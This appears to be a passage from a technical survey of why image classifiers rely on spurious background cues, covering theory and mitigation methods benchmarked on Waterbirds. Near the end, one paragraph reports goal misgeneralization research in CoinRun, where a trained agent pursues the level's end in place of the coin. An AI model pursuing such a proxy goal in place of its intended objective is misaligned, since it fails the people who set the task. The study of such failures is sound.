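Many pairs of weights classify the training images correctly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a linear classifier can separate the two labels, and training with the usual loss continues long enough, the weights approach those of the max-margin classifier, up to a common scale. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. That minimum score is the margin.

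Suppose first that every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. The only requirement is then

core weight + 2 × context weight ≥ 1

Weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the context satisfy the training constraint, with a sum of squares of 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares, 0.2, has weights of 0.2 on the core feature and 0.4 on the context. It relies more on the context because that feature is twice as large, and a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. A new waterbird on land scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier labels it a landbird.

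Now add one waterbird on land to the training set. It is a counterexample, an image whose context points to the wrong label, and it adds the requirement

core weight − 2 × context weight ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities shows that the core weight must be at least 1, and the smallest solution is (1, 0). A single counterexample therefore removes all dependence on context, even if a million other images fit the shortcut. The result with the 56 waterbirds on land was far worse, so the example leaves out something important.

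This example leaves out the details unique to each photograph, such as an oddly bent reed. Suppose that the counterexample has such a detail, of size 3. The smallest weights are now 0.41 on the core feature, 0.30 on the context and 0.39 on the detail, with a sum of squares of 0.41 instead of 1. The counterexample gets 0.41 − 0.59 + 1.18 = 1, as required. But a new waterbird on land lacks the reed and gets 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18, so it is misclassified. The classifier has memorised the counterexample, meaning that it fits the image using a detail that doesn't help it classify any other.

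Images with the usual context also have private details. The next table includes cases where every image has its own detail of size 3.

| Training images | Core weight | Context weight | Score of a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| One counterexample, no private details | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| One counterexample with a private detail | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
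| 19 usual images and 1 counterexample, all with details | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 38 usual images and 2 counterexamples, all with details | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.09 |

In the last two rows, doubling the dataset corrects the error even though counterexamples still make up 5% of the images. The classifier needs another private detail to memorise each additional counterexample, but one core weight works for all of them. So in this example, as in the counting rule, the number of counterexamples matters rather than their share. That result depends on the core feature being exactly the same in every image. Real birds vary in pose, size and plumage, so a classifier that relies on the bird may also have to memorise some images.

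### When large networks memorise the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed that more realistic case in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterised model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit every training image. In their linear model, the core feature is the label plus random noise, and the context feature has much less noise. Many other features are pure noise, which a classifier can use to memorise individual images.

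At one extreme, a classifier can fit such data using only the context, which fits the usual images easily but requires memorising the counterexamples. At the other, it can use only the core feature and memorise every image in which noise has made that feature misleading or too weak. Such images occur in all groups, so the sum of squared weights grows with the total number of images for the core-feature classifier, but with the number of counterexamples for the context classifier. If counterexamples are rare enough, the context classifier has the smaller sum. Doubling the dataset roughly doubles the sum of squared weights needed for memorisation in both cases, so unlike in the table above, the share of counterexamples matters.

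Their theorem gives conditions under which this leads to failure. At most one training image in 2,001 may be a counterexample, but there must be at least 100 counterexamples, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 images. The context must have very little noise, and the core feature must have a lot. Under these conditions, with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier very probably gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group has a worst-group error below one quarter, in the limit of very large samples. The number of noise features needed may depend on the dataset, so the theorem does not establish what happens to a network of fixed size as the data keep growing.

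The experiments with photographs weighted the training loss so that each group contributed equally, however few images it had. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group, while networks large enough to fit the training set misclassified over 60%. The Waterbirds experiment used simple classifiers of different sizes that took their input from a fixed image network. Worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small classifier and 42.4% for the best one that fitted every training image. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

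This paper's comparison of network sizes applies to weighted training, though people sometimes cite it for the general claim that larger networks depend more on spurious correlations. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. A small model cannot memorise the rare images, so weighting forces it to find a rule that works for them. A large model can memorise them, and in the linear analysis weighting then doesn't change the final classifier, but discarding most of the usual images does.

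Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples support the explanation. The context agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the core feature had 100 times the noise variance of the context. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues either replaced the context signal with noise or made the groups equally large, increasing model size no longer raised the worst-group error.

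This is hard to apply to birds. A clear photograph shows whether the bird is a duck or a sparrow, so the core feature is hardly 100 times as noisy as the background. Sagawa and colleagues chose that ratio to encourage the model to use the context.

### Why fitting more images takes larger weights

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers fail even when the object determines the label perfectly. They studied tasks that meet five conditions:

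1. The core features alone are enough to classify every image correctly.
2. Their distribution is the same in training and in use.
3. Among images with the same label, the core features and the context are independent.
4. The context takes only two values in training.
5. The core features and the context are separate inputs, so the classifier does not have to disentangle them.

The example with one counterexample and no private details meets these conditions, and its max-margin classifier ignores the context. But when Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued context feature to images of handwritten digits, a max-margin classifier used it. The stronger the correlation between context and label in training, the less accurate the classifier was after they reversed the correlation.

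Nagarajan and colleagues traced the difference to the size of the weights. A classifier using only the digits needed larger weights to fit a larger training set. They suspected, but did not prove, that this happens because larger sets include more rare and difficult images. Fitting only the few counterexamples therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the context for the usual images and putting only small weights on the digits to fit the counterexamples. They call this difference in the required weights a geometric skew.

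Let r be the size of the core weights needed to fit the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the images without using context. (Size here means the square root of the sum of squares.) If the context is +1 or −1, the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ context weight ≤ 1/r − 1

The context weight is at least 0.8 when r = 0.01 and at most 0.11 when r = 0.9. For values of r in between, the theorem's bounds are often wide. At r = 0.25, for example, they allow any weight from 0 to 3.

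The effect of a larger dataset depends on r, and both sizes in that ratio grow with the number of images. Suppose, for illustration, that they grow with the square root of that number. If counterexamples make up 1% of the images, r is then √0.01 = 0.1 whether there are a thousand images or a million, and the context weight is at least 0.37. Adding images with the same share of counterexamples would not reduce the dependence on context. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the growth in the linear case for datasets of a few thousand images, so whether r stays constant at larger sizes is unknown.

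They also tested neural networks, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. In one experiment, they tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. The loss was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish. The proposed explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels was itself a copy of the photograph, with light and dark reversed in the greenish images. The network could learn to recognise animals partly from this difference, which then made it less accurate on greenish images. An unusual setting may therefore cause errors even if it is equally unusual for every label.

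### What the network learns first

Training would reach the max-margin classifier if it continued forever. Because real training stops, the order in which the weights grow may still affect the result.

If a context feature is the same size as the core feature and agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, training begins by using the context nearly as much as the object. All weights start at zero, so every image has the same loss and contributes equally to the first change. With the usual logistic loss, the first gradient is 0.50 for the core feature and 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 for the context feature, because the 5% of counterexamples contribute with the opposite sign.

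The context weight can then persist for a long time. For a closely related loss, the exponential loss, Nagarajan and colleagues derived the weights at every moment of training. If p is the share of images in which context and label agree, and t is the training time,

core weight + context weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

core weight − context weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.95, the context weight starts at 0.90 of the core weight. This ratio falls to 0.62 at t = 10, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. The context weight rises towards 1.47 and stays there, so the dependence on context fades only because the core weight keeps growing. That growth slows over time because the images are already on the correct side, and their small losses change the weights very little.

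In this example, the classifier gets out-of-context images right throughout training because the core weight is always larger than the context weight. But early on, it would get them wrong if the context were only 1.2 times as strong in use as in training. If the context feature is twice as large as the core feature, the first gradients are 0.5 for the core weight and 0.9 for the context weight. After the first step, the score of an out-of-context image is proportional to 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.3, so the classifier gets it wrong.

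Nagarajan and colleagues call this second cause of failure a statistical skew, and they used duplicates to separate it from the first. They made two versions of every image, one with a context that matched the label and one with a context that did not, then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new requirements, so the max-margin classifier stays the same, but they change the average gradient. In experiments with digits and with small photographs of ten kinds of object, networks trained on the duplicated set depended more on the context. Similarly, many near-identical photographs of giraffes by trees might make a network depend on the trees more than one would expect from the number of distinct pictures.

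Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, extended this kind of analysis to neural networks. In their model, the network learns the context first if

context strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of training images with the usual context. For a time at the start of training, usual images then have an expected loss below that of a coin toss (ln 2, or about 0.69), and counterexamples have one above it. In the linear example, the strengths correspond to the squares of the feature sizes. A context feature twice as large has a strength of 4 against 1, so it dominates at first if it agrees with the label in more than 62.5% of the images. If the two features are equally strong, the condition never holds as long as there are counterexamples.

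The proof covers only the beginning of training and assumes a network so wide that training barely changes any single weight, which makes the network's behaviour almost linear. Fazla and Hashemi do show the expected order in a real network. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they fed it the backgrounds and the birds of the largest group separately, and its output for the backgrounds settled much sooner. But they do not define how to measure strength in a photograph, so the formula cannot predict which objects will cause trouble.

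### Simple features and complicated ones

A context can have an advantage over the object because it is larger or because it is simpler. Recognising a blue background may take little more than adding up pixel colours, while recognising a duck means combining edges, shapes and textures in many possible poses. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. People had often credited this bias for neural networks' good performance on new data.

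One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count the cuts needed to separate the labels with the best possible accuracy. The fewer the cuts, the simpler the feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of a point and all negative ones to the left, one cut is enough. If the labels alternate along a line in five blocks, four are needed.

Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time among the test examples to find out which features a network used. Accuracy drops to chance if the network depends only on the shuffled feature, and stays the same if the network ignores it. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified the images perfectly, but shuffling the vehicles did not change their accuracy, so the networks were using only the digits. One of the networks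 reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from. In a test with purely numerical data, the networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complicated ones that predicted the label equally well.

These datasets contain no counterexamples. In another experiment, which is closer to the present problem, the simple feature was uninformative in 10% of the examples and therefore at most 95% accurate, while each of the complicated features was 100% accurate. The networks still used only the simple one. Their accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples but only about 95% on new ones, so they had evidently memorised most of the exceptions. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complicated ones and reached 100%, so there was enough data to learn them.

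Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Their dataset had one linear feature, one feature that needs two cuts to separate the labels, and random noise. Training gave almost all the weight to the linear feature, even when the other feature separated the labels by a wider margin.

Extending these results to photographs is conjecture. Shah and colleagues assume that spurious features tend to be simple, but they did not measure how simple backgrounds and objects are in ordinary images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A giraffe's coat may well be simpler to recognise than the trees behind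 it, which would fit Shetty and colleagues' finding that giraffe classifiers were robust to the removal of other objects.

### Larger steps in training

The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step of gradient descent. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports experiments that varied this setting and mostly left the data and the network unchanged. In one dataset, each image contained two digits, and the network had to name the dimmer one. The brighter digit matched it in 97.5% of the training images. Other datasets used coloured digits, corrupted photographs, or digits next to photographs, and counterexamples made up 2.5% to 10% of the images.

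On these datasets, networks trained with larger steps were more accurate when the context no longer predicted the label. The result also held for a larger network on the celebrity photographs, and for Waterbirds. Most of the networks trained until they classified every training image correctly, so those with small steps were not less accurate simply because they stopped training too soon.

The proposed explanation is that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly early in training, while it still relies on the context. The network is then confidently wrong about the counterexamples, and the loss function penalises confident errors heavily. If the network gives the label suggested by the context a score of k, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) for a usual image and ln(1 + eᵏ) for a counterexample. When 2.5% of the images are counterexamples, they account for 2.5% of the total loss at k = 0,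 10% at k = 1, and 95% at k = 5. Training then acts much as if the rare images had been given more weight, and the next large steps weaken the parts of the network that depend on context. With small steps, the pressure to stop relying on context never becomes as strong, so the network can keep its shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

In support of this, the researchers found that counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training was strongly correlated with accuracy after the context stopped being predictive. This is weaker than direct evidence, because changing the learning rate may affect both quantities in other ways. The researchers describe their explanation as far from complete. In practice, the learning rate can also be raised only so far, because training breaks down when the steps are too large.

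They then studied ordinary photographs, with no added context, and estimated how much each pixel influenced the network's answer. With larger learning rates, a smaller share of the influence came from pixels that a separate program had marked as background. This suggests that part of the known benefit of large learning rates on standard tests comes from a weaker dependence on context, although the estimates of influence are approximate.

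Shah and colleagues had found no such benefit. In the experiment with the 95% accurate feature, they tried many combinations of learning rate and three other settings, and none made the networks use the better features. The two results may be compatible. In that experiment, the value of the simple feature was close to zero in the exceptional examples, so a network that relied on it would make low-confidence predictions on them, not confident errors. The mechanism proposed in 2025 depends on confident errors, so it would have little effect there. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is correct, large learning rates should help with a duck on a dry field, where the background clearly suggests a landbird, but not with a duck on a muddy bank, which suggests neither a landbird nor a waterbird.

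### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether longer training reduces a network's dependence on context. The dependence should fade, though perhaps very slowly, if the main cause is that networks learn the context first. It should remain if the cause is that the smallest weights that fit the training data use the context. Results on Waterbirds give some support to both views. Worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% when training stopped early to 60.0% when it continued until the network fitted every training image. But by then the counterexamples had been fitted too, so little loss was left to drive further improvement.

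The accounts also disagree about why classifiers underuse the object's features. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to noise in those features, while Shah and colleagues attribute it to their complexity. Nagarajan and colleagues object that neither can be the whole explanation, because they found failures even when the core features were perfectly informative and a linear classifier could use them. Their own explanation relies on the observation that larger datasets require larger weights, but they did not explain why this is so. They concluded that no single mechanism accounts for the failures, even in the simplest tasks, and that one remedy may not address every mechanism.

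The most obvious remedy is to make the groups equally large, which removes the harm in the models of Sagawa and of Nagarajan because it comes from unequal numbers. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple solutions can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group is harder for the network than another. Objects without their usual context could be such a group. Skateboards without riders appear from more varied viewpoints, so a network might need more training pictures of them than of skateboards with riders to recognise both equally well.

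## Attempts to break the correlation, 2019–2026

Most methods for weakening a classifier's dependence on context need someone to identify the out-of-context images. Some need a group label for every training image, and others only for a small separate set. A few try to do without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts existing methods similarly. Group labeling takes a lot of work because someone has to decide which contexts matter and then record them for each image.

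Researchers usually compare the methods on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 training images include 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. The dataset also has a validation set, images that developers keep out of training and use to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training.

### Making the groups equal

If all four groups are the same size, the background no longer helps to predict the bird. Subsampling achieves this by discarding images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. In Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often during training, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

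Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared subsampling and reweighting with more complicated methods. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran every combination five times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with subsampling, 87.6% with reweighting and 85.5% with ordinary training. Subsampling left only 224 training images, fewer than 5% of the total, yet networks trained on them did better on their worst group than networks trained on all the images. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn what birds look like from the 224 images alone.

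In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right time, because a large network can memorise the rare images. Subsampling remained stable, but it wastes data and becomes impractical when the smallest group has only a handful of images.

The 85.5% for ordinary training is surprisingly high. Sagawa and colleagues measured 63.7% in 2019, even though they also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The wider search for settings in 2021 probably explains much of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over two image and two text datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained networks than for training them.

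### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Equal weights do not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lets the weights depend on how well the network is doing on each group. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, group DRO minimises the largest of the group averages:

worst-group loss = the largest, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) × [sum of the penalties in group g]

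Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. Sagawa and colleagues gave an algorithm that starts with equal weights for all groups and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, and then an image from that group.
2. Compute the network's penalty on the image.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × penalty), where η is a small fixed number, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
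4. Adjust the network to reduce the penalty, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the penalty is 1.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on landbirds on land. After 50 updates for each group, waterbirds on land have about 90 times the weight of landbirds on land (e^(50 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 90). As the network improves on waterbirds on land, their penalty falls and their weight grows more slowly.

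Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, has little effect on a network that can fit every training image, because the training loss is then close to zero in all groups. With standard settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On the celebrity photographs, both methods reached 41.1%.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, made group DRO effective. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds. The network could no longer fit every image, so the training objective determined which ones it got wrong. Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training. With early stopping instead of the larger penalty, group DRO reached 86.0%.

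Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The team therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group, so that training would put more weight on small groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a full search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, against 88.0% for reweighting.

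Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has defined. If the group labels record whether the background is land or water, but a branch in the picture also predicts the type of bird, the objective does not discourage the network from using the branch.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have good features for recognising birds and still, in its last layer, give too much weight to the ones that respond to water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that changes only these final weights:

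1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set with equal groups, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the validation images, repeated the third step with ten random selections, and averaged the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Other methods already used the same labelled images to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argued that anyone who has such images should also train on them.

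The method can work only if ordinary training has already produced useful features of the bird. This was checked by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their usual background, then testing them on birds against plain grey.

| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
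| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without any images of birds out of context misclassified most of its worst group, yet it classified birds on a grey background almost as accurately as the other networks did. It must have had features that distinguished the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted.

Some of those features may have come from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit at the top and a harder picture below, much like the digits and vehicles of Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could identify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone. At 100%, this still worked when the lower picture was a digit or clothing, but less well when it was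 a vehicle. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored the vehicles, because they had tested which features determined a network's answers, and a network can compute a feature without using it.

Retraining only the last layer cannot separate cues that the earlier layers have merged. If one feature responds to both webbed feet and waves, a classifier that uses it relies partly on the background. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

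### Using a first network's mistakes

If a network relies on the background, its mistakes are a guide to the out-of-context images. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used this to avoid labelling the training set. They train a first network for a limited time and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second network from the start, with each of those images counted λ times:

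total loss = λ × (sum of penalties on the collected images) + (sum of penalties on all the others)

Suppose the first network misclassifies exactly the 240 out-of-context images in Waterbirds. With λ = 20, they count as 4,800 images against 4,555 others. The background then predicts the type of bird correctly only about half the time, so it is no longer a useful clue.

If the first network trains for too long, it fits every image and leaves no mistakes to collect. If it trains too briefly, its mistakes include many ordinary images it has not yet learned. Blurred or mislabelled images also end up in the collection, whatever their background. The stopping time and λ therefore need careful tuning, and Liu and colleagues tuned them on a validation set with group labels.

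Averaged over four image and text datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, but Idrissi and colleagues measured 85.6%, almost the same as their 85.5% for well-tuned ordinary training. They also found that without group labels in the validation set, the method's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points over their four datasets, compared with 15.6 for ordinary training.

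### Comparing several collections

The strength of a spurious correlation often differs between places, and this variation can help identify the correlation as spurious without group labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows. In one country, 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, and in another 90%. Developers usually merge and shuffle such collections, which discards the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies while the shape of a cow does not.

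Giving the two collections different weights does not help, because any mixture of them still has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every collection. They call this method invariant risk minimisation and each collection an environment.

The standard test uses coloured digits, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes. Each digit is labelled low or high, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time in the merged training data.

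Finding the best classifier separately for each environment at every step would be slow, so the practical version adds a penalty:

total loss = sum over environments of [average loss + λ × slope²]

The slope measures how quickly an environment's loss would change if all the network's scores became slightly larger. It is zero if the scores already have the best size for that environment. For a classifier that uses only colour, the best weight is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in the second. For the merged data it is 1.73, which is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, giving slopes of +0.087 and −0.087. A classifier that uses only shape has the same best weight in both environments, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so its slopes are zero. Colour still gives the lower average loss, at 0.42 against 0.56. The total is lower for shape than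 for this colour rule only if λ is above about 19.

The penalty has proved unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variations of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found that the method did no better than ordinary training on two adaptations of the coloured digits. A network given the digits in grey classified them without difficulty, so the shapes contained enough information.

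Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, carried out the best-known test of it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared it with other methods on seven image datasets, including coloured digits and the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. All the methods had the same chance to tune their settings, and none clearly beat well-tuned ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a developer who chooses them by looking at the test environment uses information that would not be available in practice.

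Invariant risk minimisation does not apply directly to Waterbirds because the dataset is not divided into environments. A related method, EIIL, uses a first network's errors to divide the images into artificial environments. Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 77.2%.

### Training on a chosen subset

Since subsampling worked so well with group labels, researchers have looked for ways to choose a good subset without them. One obvious starting point was methods for shrinking datasets, which score each image by how difficult or unusual it is and keep, for example, the highest-scoring images. These methods are usually meant to save computing time and are judged by average accuracy.

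Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores for ranking training examples and five selection rules on ten image and text datasets. One score measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. Out-of-context images tend to score highly on it, so keeping the highest-scoring, or most difficult, images weakens the correlation. When networks were trained on 40% of the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the most difficult images, 58.2% with a random selection and 30.2% with the easiest.

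This rule is not dependable. On the celebrity photographs, the easiest 40% gave 79.0% and the most difficult gave 38.3%. Very small subsets of difficult images also did badly on several datasets, even though the correlation was weakest there. Dharmasiri and colleagues then used group labels to make subsets with equal numbers of images from each group. Choosing the most difficult images within each group worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worked worse. Such images may be mislabelled or too unusual for the network to learn much from. Leaving out the most difficult 3% helped in some of the smallest subsets.

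A single score cannot tell whether an image is difficult because of its background or because of the bird. Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the two, building on their analysis of what a network learns first:

1. Train a first network and, after every pass through the data, give more weight to the images it finds easiest. This encourages it to rely on the background.
2. Freeze the first network and train a second one. During training, add the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second network's output, so that the second gains little by learning the background again.
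3. Average each image's loss over the course of training, separately for the two networks. The first average indicates how unusual the background is, and the second how difficult the bird is.
4. Keep the images with unusual backgrounds, fill the remaining places from the others according to the second score, and train an ordinary network on the result.

A 10% subset of Waterbirds, about 480 images, can hold all 240 out-of-context images and an equal number of in-context ones. If the first score sorted the images perfectly, the background would match the label half the time. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and two other datasets in which the background predicts the label: MetaShift, which consists of natural photographs, and UrbanCars-B, which combines cars with city and country scenes.

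| Training images | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Most difficult 10%, by a single score | 88.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% with groups as equal as possible | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The single score did well on Waterbirds but very badly on the other two datasets, so a method's success on Waterbirds is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. The two scores did about as well as group labels on two of the datasets and better on MetaShift. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% with all the images to 92.8%.

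The method assumes that the network learns the context before the object. If the object is easier to learn, as a giraffe may be, the first network could learn it instead, and the two scores would lose their intended meaning. The results also come from the method's own developers, who averaged over three runs.

### The methods in recent comparisons

The newest broad comparison is the one by Fazla and Hashemi. In the following table, the earlier figures come from the studies described above.

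| Method | Group labels needed | Earlier worst-group result on Waterbirds | Figure in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7% (2019), 85.5% (2021) | 81.2% |
| Equal groups | Training and validation images | 88.0% (2019), 89.1% (2021) | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% (2019), 87.1% (2021) | 91.4% |
| Training twice | Validation images | 86.7% (2021) | 86.0% |
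| New last layer | Validation images | 92.9% (2022) | 92.1% |
| Subset chosen by two scores | None | – | 91.9% |

The 2026 figures for group DRO, training twice and the new last layer were copied from published results, so they are not evidence that anyone has reproduced the methods. The small differences between the top methods are not meaningful either. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for the new last layer, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports only 82.2% for group DRO.

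Results for ordinary training vary by more than 20 points between studies, which is more than the difference between most of the other methods. A new method can therefore look impressive because its developers compared it with a poorly tuned baseline.

Papers also sometimes disagree about whether a method needs group labels. Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL as needing none, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists it among the methods that need them for validation.

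### How many counterexamples are enough

A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 89.1% on Waterbirds when trained on equal groups of 56 images. With ordinary training on the whole set, the same 56 images of waterbirds on land were often too few, so the number needed depends heavily on how they are used in training. On the celebrity photographs, whose smallest group is much larger, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 47.8% even after Sagawa and colleagues tuned it, compared with 88.9% for group DRO.

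Most of these methods fail when there are no counterexamples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removing the counterexamples lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%. Without counterexamples, there is also no balanced set for retraining the last layer.

Methods that look for difficult images lose less accuracy without counterexamples, but they still lose some. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares results with 5% counterexamples and with none. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to images the biased network gets wrong.

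When a training set lacks counterexamples, a network can still learn from other images that the background can vary independently of the object. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes networks trained on images and text and trains them further to ignore backgrounds before they learn the Waterbirds task. It reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% whether or not the Waterbirds training set contains counterexamples.

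In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels in which the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had not lost the ability to play. In every training level, reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward. The experiment also showed that including a few training levels with the coin elsewhere can change what the program learns to do.

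Langosco and colleagues then trained other programs with the coin at a random position in a small share of the levels. The programs ignored the coin less often when this share was larger. Unlike a classifier that learns from a fixed set of photographs, a program in a generated game can keep encountering new counterexamples, so it cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The result may therefore underestimate how many photographs a classifier needs.

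### When one shortcut replaces another

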